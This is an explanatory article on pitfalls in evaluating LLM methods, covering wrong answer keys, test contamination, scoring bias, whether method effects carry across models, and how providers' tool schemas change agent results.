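A model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so researchers who select the questions that models fail also select questions with wrong keys. If 5% of the draft questions have a wrong key and models pass 80% of the rest, then questions with wrong keys make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or 21%, of the failed questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a much harder test whose organisers screened out questions that leading models could answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which 16 official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The error rate among the original submissions is unknown, so the review does not show how many of the errors came from the screening.

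Builders can reduce these risks by filtering with several models and checking the results by hand. *ARCH-B* (2026), an architecture benchmark, screened 2,200 questions with four models, kept the 1,013 that at most half of the models answered correctly, and reviewed these manually. It treated a question that every model missed as possibly ambiguous or invalid. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, checks for bias by comparing models used in the filtering with other models. This check is weak because only one exact model version appeared in both the filtering and the main evaluation. For a comparison of methods, the most informative check is to report the effect on the unfiltered drafts as well.

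### Developing and testing on the same tasks

Every adjustment researchers make after looking at the results can inflate the score on those tasks, just as choosing the best of 20 prompts does. They may reword an instruction because task 17 failed, then add an example that fixes task 23. If they do this only for A, its lead will tend to shrink on tasks they didn't use during development.

Setting some tasks aside at the start and running them only once keeps researchers from tuning their method to the test tasks. Simpson and colleagues did this for their six random tasks, adjusting their guidance on one half of the cases and testing it on the other. For the three tasks they chose, they applied the split only afterwards. These tasks, which had the weaker safeguard, also produced their largest leads over the two Claude models. If the same people wrote all 40 tasks to suit planning, even a proper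 split would leave both halves suited to planning.

The problem can also build up across a field. Bean and colleagues note that when many teams try to improve on one popular benchmark, the field keeps the methods that suit that benchmark, even if no team does anything wrong.

### Answer keys that accept only one form

A scoring program that uses exact matching may reject "3 pm" if the answer key says "15:00". This can bias a comparison of methods, because a method can change how a model words its answer. Suppose methods A and B both reach the right answer 70% of the time, but the program rejects 5% of A's right answers and 20% of B's. A then scores 66.5% and B scores 56%, so A appears 10.5 points better even though the methods are equally accurate. The risk is widespread, since 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching at least in part.

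In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much scoring rules contribute to differences between prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual automatic scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Under that rule, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. When another language model instead judged whether each answer matched the key, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

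The ranking of models also became more stable. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. This ranking covers only four models, however, and the improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. On MATH, the correlation for all seven models barely changed (0.959 to 0.965) because the existing program already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, so a careful scoring program can work as well as a model judge.

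Prompts still made some difference. When people marked a sample of the answers, 27% of questions had a right answer under some of the 12 templates and a wrong answer under others.

Missing answers can cause the same kind of error. Simpson and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their work that GPT-5.3 solved 3 of 11 difficult insurance cases. Their software had cut off some responses before the answer appeared and counted them as wrong. The corrected score was 7 of 11. Responses are especially likely to be cut off when a method makes the model write more before answering.

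Researchers can find most of these problems by reading a sample of failures from each method without knowing which method produced them. When a task changes something, such as the time of a meeting, the scoring program can check the calendar and ignore the wording of the reply.

### Test items in the training data

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included test items or close copies of them, so the model may remember an answer without working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated, and that rewording questions lowered the scores of six models by 7.0 points on average. Such a drop does not prove memorisation, because models can also be sensitive to wording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded six benchmarks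 and found that the scores of 34 models fell significantly while their ranking stayed fairly stable.

Contamination can bias a comparison of two methods, A and B, even when both use the same model and therefore the same memory. If both methods recall every contaminated answer, those items show no difference and the effect only shrinks. With 20% of items contaminated, a true advantage of 15 points for A would appear as 12. However, the methods can also differ in how well they elicit a remembered answer. B may present the question in its familiar wording, while A first rephrases it or breaks it into steps. If B then passes all the contaminated items and A only half, A's observed advantage is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 50 = 2 points. The bias could equally favour A if its prompt led to better recall.

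If a method's effect differs between old public items and new items of the same kind and difficulty, the difference suggests contamination. New, unpublished items are the surest protection until someone publishes them or a provider trains on requests that contain them.

### What hand curation does well

Researchers who write their own tasks can keep them private, make sure that each has a clear answer and have experts check every one. For *OODEval*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 50 software design tasks from public code repositories, academic papers and university courses, using only material newer than the training data of the models they tested. Three experienced researchers independently reviewed every task, corrected the reference designs and settled disagreements by discussion. Each reviewer spent about 100 hours, or two hours per task, which would be impractical for thousands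 of tasks.

Real requests are often ambiguous or private, and many have no agreed answer. Researchers who have access to them can draw requests at random, rewrite them to remove personal details, and have experts write and check the answers. They should also report how many requests they discarded and why, because dropping every ambiguous request would again change the population that the tasks represent.

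## Does a method that wins on one model win on others?

If the researchers in the 40-task example run both methods on other models, the scores will almost certainly change, but not every change counts against their claim.

### Three kinds of difference between models

Suppose for now that they have enough tasks to ignore chance. On the original model, planning first (method A) scores 70% and calling functions at once (method B) scores 55%. A stronger model might give these results:

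| | A | B | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
| Second model | 90% | 75% | +15 points |

The absolute scores differ by 20 points, but planning adds the same amount on both models, so the claim that A beats B by 15 points survives. Alternatively, the effect might change in size:

| | A | B | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
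| Second model | 90% | 85% | +5 points |

A is still the better method, but its lead is now too small to justify much extra cost. Finally, the effect might change sign:

| | A | B | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 55% | +15 points |
| Second model | 85% | 90% | −5 points |

Only this last result reverses the advice to use A.

Whether an effect differs in size between models can depend on the scale used to measure it. On the original model, planning raises the pass rate from 55% to 70%, which multiplies the odds of passing (the pass rate divided by the failure rate) by 1.9, from 1.22 to 2.33. If planning also multiplied the odds by 1.9 for a model that scores 85% without it, that model's score would rise to about 91.5%. The effect would then be smaller in percentage points, 6.5 instead of 15, but the same as an odds ratio. A change of sign is more robust, because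 it appears on every scale that keeps higher scores higher.

Chance can also produce an apparent reversal. With 40 tasks, the standard error of each method effect is about 9 points, so the difference between two such effects has a standard error of about 13 points if they vary independently. Leads of +15 on one model and −5 on another would differ by 20 ± 25 points (95% interval), which is compatible with no difference. If planning truly added 5 points on both models, two 40-task comparisons would still point in opposite directions about 40% of the time. A lead that is significant on one model but not on the other does not show that the effects differ, so researchers have to test the difference directly.

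### Why the effect of a method varies

A method often supplies something a model lacks. An instruction to plan may help a model that often acts too soon, but be redundant for one whose developer trained it to reason before acting. A method may also require a format that one model handles well and another does not. And a model that already scores 95% without planning can gain at most 5 points from it, but can lose up to 95.

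*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) contains several of these patterns in one experiment. The researchers had three models turn written requirements for an underwater vehicle into formal software designs. In one method, the model answered a single request at each stage. In the other, further requests checked and repaired its work. They ran each combination ten times:

| Model | Valid syntax, single request | Valid syntax, with checks | Valid final design, single request | Valid final design, with checks |
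|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 50% | 100% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-max | 0% | 80% | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Qwen3-max always left out a required declaration at the top of the file, and the checks usually restored it. Sonnet's syntax was already perfect, so the checks could not improve it. Sonnet's programs for building the final design failed with either method because the checks could not repair their errors. The measured benefit would have ranged from very large in a study of DeepSeek-V4 alone to none in a study of Sonnet alone. However, all ten runs used the same vehicle, so they measure how consistently each model handled one job, not how it would handle others.

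### Asking for five estimates instead of one

People can sometimes improve a guess by making several and averaging them. In November 2026, Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested whether asking language models for several estimates reduces their biases. In the direct format, a model gave one number. In the multi-estimate format, it gave five estimates with a weight for each, and software calculated the weighted average. Jhang fixed the hypotheses in advance and tested five models in six configurations, with Gemini 3.8 Flash run at two settings.

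The clearest reversal came from a check in which Jhang told the model how a situation had turned out, asked how likely that outcome was, and counted any shortfall from 100% as error. Asking for five estimates increased the error of gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points (interval 7.6 to 13.8) and reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points (interval 1.1 to 7.4). Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. Jhang ran both models through the same command-line program at the same effort setting, although the provider's hidden instructions may have differed.

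The results on *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, suggest that one reason for such reversals is that models differ in how much bias there is to correct. An index of 0 means that the number has no influence, and 1 means that the estimate moves in full proportion to it. The multi-estimate format reduced the index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang reports both changes descriptively, not as confirmed effects.

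A later exploratory experiment compared other ways of asking. The models read short stories containing a starting probability and some evidence, and had to combine the two. In one condition they gave a single estimate. In another they first wrote down the starting probability and the shift that the evidence justified. The table gives the average error in percentage points, so lower is better:

| Model | Single estimate | Written steps | Change in error |
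|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (120B) | 24.05 | 16.73 | −7.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.25 | 27.49 | +1.24 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 11.09 | 15.39 | +4.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.70 | 25.36 | +9.66 |

The written steps helped Nemotron considerably and harmed GPT-4o mini even more, while gpt-oss-120b had no room to improve. Each average covers about 40 answers from only eight stories, so the smaller changes mean little. The same experiment shows that the requested format can also matter. When Jhang asked for five estimates in any order, Nemotron gave only one line in 55 of 70 responses. When the prompt asked for a best estimate first and then five more in ascending order, Nemotron did this in only five.

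Averaging over models can hide differences between them. In a preregistered follow-up with four models, Jhang measured how far answers changed when a question described the same facts as successes or as failures. Asking for estimates in ascending order changed this gap by an insignificant 0.7 points on average. For Qwen3-8B alone, it widened the gap by 4.3 points (interval 1.2 to 8.2).

### One agent or several

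A *multi-agent* design divides a job among several copies of a model with different roles, such as planning and checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one single-agent and four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, using nine models from three families. Compared with the single agent's score, the multi-agent scores ranged from 80.8% higher on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70.0% lower on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from these results: extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. If the rule is right, whether a multi-agent design helps or hurts depends on the model's ability.

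Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a preregistered test of the rule in October 2026. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model on simulated customer service for airlines, retail and telecoms. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and area that passed their basic checks, and about equally well in the other. In the two combinations where the rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

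The team almost always did worse than the single agent, but the size of the gap varied widely between models. In the telecoms area, it was 11 points for GPT-5 mini and 81 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of this variation comes from the design of the test. Yang and Shi limited each team's output to a multiple of what the single agent usually wrote, and the Gemini team reached this limit in 68% of its conversations. The team's planner also could not see the tool definitions, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. The results are therefore strong evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

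Two other studies support the idea that extra agents help weak models most. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of multi-agent designs shrinks as models improve, and *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a modest benefit, mainly for weaker models. By contrast, *PublicAgent* (2025) tested what each agent contributed to data analysis and found that specialised agents were as useful to the strongest model as to weaker ones.

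Yang and Shi prove that a common way of testing this idea is biased. Researchers often plot each model's gain from extra agents against its single-agent score and look for a downward slope. But the gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so a lucky single-agent run raises the baseline and lowers the gain at the same time. If the true slope is β and a share λ of the variance in the baseline scores reflects real ability, the measured slope tends towards

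λβ − (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.8 and no true relationship (β = 0), the measured slope is −0.2, so a model that scores 10 points higher appears to gain 2 points less. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability in the other two areas. They then estimated a slope of −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, which is too wide to tell whether stronger models gain less.

Unequal effort is another source of conflicting results. A multi-agent system usually writes much more text than a single agent, and extra text can improve answers by itself. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both designs the same number of reasoning tokens and found that single agents consistently did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts. According to *PACE* (2026), which pools results from several studies, multi-agent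 designs in Tran and Kiela's data did better only with a very small budget, leading by 7.7 points at 100 tokens but trailing slightly from 500 upwards.

*PACE* finds that multi-agent designs scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single agent answering once, over 358 comparisons, but scored higher in 37% of them. Some of those gains are probably noise, but a well-chosen division of work can help a great deal. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a task with a large amount of text on which an expert's design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically generated designs failed. A study that tests one model and one design could easily overestimate or underestimate how well multi-agent systems work in general.

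### Retrieval or long context

To answer questions about a long document, developers can give the model the whole text or use *retrieval*, in which software first selects the passages that seem relevant. Which method works better depends on how well the model handles long inputs. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes how the results changed as the models did. In one earlier study, Llama 2 70B with retrieval and a short input matched a version of the same model that read the full document, and used far less computation. A later study used GPT-4, which could read longer inputs, and found that giving it entire documents worked better on several benchmarks.

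Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, reviewed the conflicting studies and ran a larger comparison, after removing questions that models could answer without the document. Providing full documents generally worked better than retrieval, especially for questions about Wikipedia articles, but retrieval did better on dialogues and general questions. Developers can also vary how much text they retrieve. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes more than 2,000 experiments on 13 models by Databricks, a data company, in which the best amount depended on both the model and the task. The best setting for one model is thus a poor guide to the best setting for another, even if retrieval helps both.

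### Changing a model's internal activity

*Steering* methods alter the numbers inside a model while it produces an answer. They often rely on an assumption about how models work internally that researchers may have checked on only a few models. One such method, DoLa, is based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges gradually through a model's layers, its successive stages of computation. It compares the final layer's word probabilities with those of an earlier layer and favours words that became more probable between the two. Its inventors reported results only for the Llama 1 family.

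Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table gives the percentage of questions on which five of them ranked the correct answer first in TruthfulQA, a test with tempting false answers:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | +6 points |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | +3 points |
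| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | −3 points |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | −5 points |

With DoLa, two of the ten models improved, five stayed the same and three did worse. Da Silva and colleagues used the settings that gave DoLa its highest score on each model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the losses, though the smallest loss may be due to chance. In the four models they examined internally, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose at the same layer, which left little for DoLa to detect by comparing layers.

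They found similar inconsistency in function vectors and task vectors, two methods that condense worked examples into a set of numbers and insert these into the model. They tested both on up to 36 models and 11 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital, and counted how often each method achieved at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples in the prompt would give. Function vectors did so in 20% of combinations of model and task with their usual settings, and in 52% after a search for the best settings. Task vectors did so in 35%. The choice of layer mattered greatly and the best layer varied between models, so a setting found on one model may fail on another even where the method can work.

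### Evidence for stability

These studies do not show that most method effects reverse. Researchers have more reason to publish a failure to generalise than a success, and some comparisons of methods do carry over. Kim and colleagues could predict the best of their five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, but their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so the best design was easier to predict than its score. *PILAPS* (2026), which tests how models interpret implied meaning, tried a smaller change, using three prompt wordings on six models. Wording made no detectable difference to overall accuracy (p = 0.81), and its effect did not differ detectably between models of different origin (p = 0.36). With only six models, though, the test could have missed a modest interaction.

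There is more evidence about rankings of models. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), 15 models summarised 850 European legal documents using three prompts of increasing detail. The rankings under different prompts had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.683, which means that, on average, about 84% of pairs of models kept their order when the prompt changed. Individual models moved by up to seven places, mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart.

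Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, tested seven models on adding logging statements, the lines of code that record what a program is doing. For statements removed from finished code, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and second in all six programming languages, and the rankings had a mean correlation of 0.912 across languages. But on 744 cases from the history of real projects, where developers had added a statement during maintenance, the top two models varied by language.

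Other rankings are much less stable. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) compared six models as judges of text and found that seven of the 15 pairs changed order between languages. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), different ways of measuring persuasiveness produced rankings with a mean correlation of 0.25. Most of the agreement came from the smallest models ranking near the bottom. Among the five models accessed through providers' interfaces, the mean correlation was zero. Including weak models can therefore make a ranking look more stable than it is for the models people are choosing between.

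Even a stable ranking of models is only indirect evidence about methods. Suppose three models score 80, 60 and 40 with method A, and 78, 63 and 38 with method B. Both methods rank the models identically, yet A is better for two models and worse for the other. This can happen whenever the gaps between models are larger than the effects of the methods. In the German benchmark, the best and worst models were 24 points apart, while the most detailed prompt raised the average score by 2 points over the plainest. That rise is more relevant to comparing methods than the ranking is, but an average can rise even if some models do worse.

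Fewer studies directly compare how methods rank on different models. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly adding them to a prompt affected each model's responses. The correlation between rankings was 0.12 for Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3. The only clear correlation was between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o mini (0.44). Noise probably explains part of this disagreement. Even on a single model, one of Du and colleagues' prompt rankings had a correlation of just 0.56 between sets of 50 questions. If the adjective rankings were equally noisy, two models with identical true rankings would have a correlation of about 0.56. The correlations between model families are far lower, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

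### What one model can establish

One case is enough to prove that something can happen. DoLa's gain on Llama 1 shows that comparing layers can make a model more truthful, even though the method failed on Qwen 2. A single sound counterexample also refutes the claim that a method always helps. Showing that planning can improve tool use therefore requires only one model, provided that the improvement is real. The 40-task result does not establish this, because its confidence interval includes zero. Even a clear improvement would support only the claim that planning can help, which is much weaker than the claim that planning is better. It would give someone with another model a reason to try planning, but not to adopt it untested.

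Some research also requires too much work on each model to repeat on ten. Explaining why a method works may require inspecting the model's internal activity or reading hundreds of its answers. This work can justify a broader claim if it identifies the condition on which the effect depends, since others can then check that condition on their own models. Da Silva and colleagues did a similar check when they looked for the gradual build-up that DoLa assumes. A study that reports only pass rates on one model cannot justify a broader claim this way, because it has explored neither the mechanism nor other models.

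Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks which findings about a model's internal mechanisms should carry over to others. The same mechanism might appear in two models in any of five respects:

- **Function:** some component in each model does the same job.
- **Development:** the component appears at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** it sits at a similar depth in the model.
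- **Relations:** it interacts with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** it corresponds to a similar geometric structure in the model's internal numbers.

A finding can carry over to another model in some respects but not in others. Trott expects mechanisms that work directly on tokens and help the model predict the next token, which is its basic training task, to be the most likely to carry over, and concepts that people have defined in advance to be less likely.

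To test this, Trott studied attention heads, components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Some heads look mainly at the token immediately before the current one, which is useful for almost any prediction. Trott followed these heads through the training of four sizes of the Pythia model, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting values. The heads emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training in all four sizes, though somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position in the model varied much more than their timing.

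This fits the steering results, where the best layer for an intervention differed widely between models. It is also a favourable case, because all the models shared a basic design and training data, and Trott measured what the heads attended to without establishing what they contributed to the models' answers. If researchers had found that planning helps by preventing models from forgetting earlier steps, Trott's account would support predicting that it helps other models that otherwise forget them. When the cause of a 15-point lead is unknown, the account gives no reason to expect the same lead on another model.

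Reiter, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (March 2026), argues that score differences between obsolete models soon lose their value, but that a failure they all share may reveal a lasting limit of the technology. The example is a medical trial with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. People who used one of these models to work out what was wrong in a described case did worse than people who used other sources, such as a search engine. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the case description directly. The difficulty was largely in communication between people and models, which more medical knowledge alone might not fix.

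That argument depends on finding the same problem in several models, so it offers little support for a study of one. A shared failure may also reflect training practices that were common at the time but that developers later changed. Reiter doubts that a small advantage of one prompt over another on GPT-4o would persist on GPT-5.4. In the 40-task example, the researchers might find that their model kept booking meetings in the wrong time zone with or without a plan. Repeating those tasks on a few unrelated models would then make a better case for a lasting problem than measuring the advantage of planning more precisely on the original model.

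## How far do results depend on the provider's tool schema?

In the 40-task example, the researchers declared their functions in one provider's format. That tool schema is *s* in the formula τ(A, B; m, s, h), and the provider controls part of it.

### One function in two formats

Suppose one of the functions moves a meeting and can also notify the guests. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide, a developer could declare it like this:

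```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "move_meeting",
  "description": "Move a meeting to a new start time.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "meeting_id": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string"},
      "notify": {"type": ["boolean", "null"]}
    },
    "required": ["meeting_id", "start", "notify"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
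}
```

In the format of Anthropic's *Define tools*, the same function could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "move_meeting",
  "description": "Move a meeting to a new start time.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "meeting_id": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string"},
      "notify": {"type": "boolean"}
    },
    "required": ["meeting_id", "start"]
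  }
}
```

Both declarations use JSON, a common text notation for structured data, and describe the arguments in the same standard, JSON Schema. One calls the arguments "parameters" and the other "input_schema", which is a trivial difference. The treatment of "notify" could matter more. OpenAI recommends always turning on its strict mode, which requires developers to list every argument as required. An optional argument must therefore accept an empty value, "null", and the model has to fill it in on every call. In the second declaration, the model can simply leave it out. (Anthropic has a strict mode too, but this declaration doesn't use it.)

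The replies also differ, since OpenAI returns the arguments as a JSON string that the developer's software has to decode, while Anthropic returns them as an already decoded object. OpenAI itself has two formats, because its Chat Completions interface nests the tool declaration one level deeper than its Responses interface does. GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through Responses, so a team that moves to it from an older model on Chat Completions changes the format along with the model.

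### What the provider adds

Before a request reaches the model, the provider turns the tool declarations into text and adds them to the system prompt. OpenAI uses a syntax it has trained the model on. Anthropic builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own instructions. An older Anthropic page, *Implement tool use*, gives the template, which puts formatting instructions first, then the functions, then the developer's system prompt. According to that page, software extracted the calls from the model's output by pattern matching, so the structured object the developer received was not necessarily what the model had written.

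Providers also restrict tool names. Anthropic accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, up to 64 characters. Researchers would have to rename a benchmark function called "geometry.circumference" before testing Anthropic's models, and if they keep the old name for another provider, the two providers' models receive different tool definitions.

Strict mode uses *constrained decoding*. While the model writes a call, software rules out every token that would break the schema, as Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains. Both companies support only part of JSON Schema in this mode, so researchers may have to simplify a complicated declaration to use it.

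OpenAI and Anthropic also give different advice. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and warns that examples may harm the performance of reasoning models, while Anthropic provides an optional field for examples. Researchers who follow each provider's advice will give their models different schemas, but a shared schema may suit one model better than another.

### Rewriting a schema without changing the task

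These details would hardly matter if models handled equivalent schemas equally well. In September 2026, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested whether they do. They took an original schema and rewrote it with nine operators, shown here for a function that sets a thermostat:

| Operator | What changes |
|---|---|
| Merge | One general function replaces several, and an argument selects the job |
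| Split | Separate functions for heating, cooling and so on replace the "mode" argument |
| Nest arguments | The arguments move inside a single object |
| Rename | The function gets a prefix or a meaningless name such as "fn_1748c5" |
| Strip descriptions | The explanations disappear, but names and types remain |
| Reorder arguments | The arguments appear in a different order |
| Transaction | The model opens a transaction, sends each argument in its own call and then confirms |
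| Reference resolution | The model first exchanges a value, such as "upstairs", for a reference to it |
| Schema discovery | The model has to request the list of functions and arguments before calling one |

Software translated every call made under a rewritten schema back into the original action. Liu and colleagues checked rewrites by expressing a task's known solution in the new schema, running it, and confirming that it produced the same actions and end state. About 50,000 of these checks revealed three programming errors before model testing began and none afterwards.

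The main test used 12 simulated domains, such as home heating, calendars and car navigation, with 168 functions in total. Each of the 2,748 requests needed between one and six calls, and a model passed only if its actions matched the solution exactly. A call that broke the schema produced an error message, and the model could then try again. The test covered nine open models on all 32 variants (the original and 31 rewrites) and two models accessed through providers, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 variants.

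Success ranged from 0% to 97%, although the tasks and available actions stayed the same. The scores of GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash each changed by 32 points between equivalent schemas. Merging all of a domain's functions into one lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models. Splitting functions lowered success much less, even when it produced more than ten times the original number.

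The median conceals large differences between models, which also depend on how the merged function takes its arguments. In a *flat* layout, it has one long list of optional arguments, each labelled with the job it belongs to. In a *nested* layout, the model names the job and puts the arguments in one shared object. In a *union* layout, there is a separate object for every job, and the model fills in exactly one. The table gives the success rates of four models:

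| Model | Original schema | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 75% | 43% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% | 3% |

The flat layout did 21 points better than the union layout on Qwen2.5-32B and 76 points worse on Gemma. With 2,748 tasks per cell, chance cannot explain this reversal. Researchers who tested only one of these models would have confidently recommended a way to merge tools that does worse on the other.

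Spreading one action over several calls was even harder for most older models. Qwen3-4B's pass rate fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. The two Qwen3.5 models, which are newer, still passed at least 75% of the tasks in both cases.

Nesting the arguments of an ordinary function, removing descriptions and reordering arguments each moved success by at most 4 points on every open model. Meaningless names cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27% but changed the other eight models' scores by no more than 3 points. Names and descriptions mostly duplicate each other, so a model can usually manage with one of them. With all 168 functions visible, Qwen3-4B scored 71% without prefixes on the names and 70% with them. It scored 77% when shown only one domain's functions, so the number of visible tools had a larger effect than the prefixes.

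Models often chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form. Qwen3-30B passed only 7% of tasks with fully merged tools, largely because it kept calling the old functions by name. When Liu and colleagues executed the actions that its invalid calls referred to, its success rate rose by 69 percentage points, to about its level with the original schema.

### Method effects that change with the schema

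If a schema lowers the scores of methods A and B equally, the method effect stays the same, so the results above do not by themselves undermine a comparison of methods. But Liu and colleagues also tried two simple methods on Qwen3-4B under each schema. One adds a sentence to the prompt that explains how to call the tools. The other forces the model's first call to be valid. Their effects, in percentage points, depended heavily on the schema:

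| Schema | Explanatory sentence | Forced valid first call |
|---|---|---|
| Fully merged | +28 | +29 |
| Schema discovery | +45 | +2 |
| Transaction | +6 | −11 |
| Reference resolution | +3 | +7 |
| Nested arguments | +1 | +1 |

Forcing a valid first call therefore looks very useful, useless or harmful on the same model and tasks, depending on a choice that a study might describe in one line.

Training also helped mainly with the kinds of schema it covered. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Its score with merged tools rose by 11 points after training on the original schema alone, and by 43 points after training on a mixture of seven schemas that included merging. For schema discovery, the gains were 6 and 68 points. In a separate experiment, training on example solutions carried over to new combinations of familiar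 changes (+8.8 points), but hardly at all to new kinds of change (−2.4 and +1.2 points). A model's skill with one format may therefore largely reflect what its developer trained it on.

The main environment is synthetic. Liu and colleagues wrote the domains by hand, made every argument required, and had another model phrase the requests. They then rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks and tested two models. On BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 67 points, compared with 1 point in the synthetic environment. Part of this gap may come from a stricter rule in these runs, which gave the model no error message or second try after an invalid call. Removing descriptions, which was harmless in the synthetic environment, lowered the same model's score by 23 points on BFCL, whose tools rely more on them. On a benchmark of 50 airline tasks,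 few differences were large relative to the standard error of 6 to 7 points.

### Plain words, code and compact notations

*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, October 2025) changed the form of the call itself, replacing JSON with plain words. The model thinks briefly about the request, then lists every tool and writes "yes" or "no" after each. Across ten models, accuracy rose from 69.1% with the providers' built-in (*native*) calls to 87.5%. Every model improved, by about 6 points for GPT-5 and more than 50 for Kimi K2.

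The plain-words method differs from native calling in more than its format. It puts the choice of tools in a separate request, asks the model to think first, and makes it consider every tool explicitly. Any of these could produce part of the gain. The tools also took no arguments, so the study didn't test the part of a call where structure is most useful. Johnson and colleagues ran 6,400 trials, but these came from only 32 hand-written messages, and GPT-5's gain is equivalent to two of those messages.

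*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with short Python programs on 309 BFCL items that require arguments. Code matched or beat JSON on 11 of 14 models, but its average across all 14 was lower (77.0% against 78.6%). The other three models, all from OpenAI, lost 20 to 27 points each with code because they wrote the two characters "\n" where the program needed an actual line break, which made it crash. Without those three models, code leads by an average of 4.3 points.

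Patel and colleagues attribute the crashes to the models, because the same prompt worked with GPT-5-nano. This shows that the prompt does not make every model fail, but the three models that failed might still have worked with a different prompt or a more tolerant program. They also attribute success with code to model generation, but generation does not fully explain the results, since GPT-5.4-mini failed and the older GPT-5 did not.

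When using JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 issued every required call on tasks that needed up to 70 at once, but none of its attempts was complete at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol did not have this problem. Patel and colleagues suspect the cause is the way Anthropic's models write many calls together. If so, comparing code with JSON on very large batches would partly measure one provider's format.

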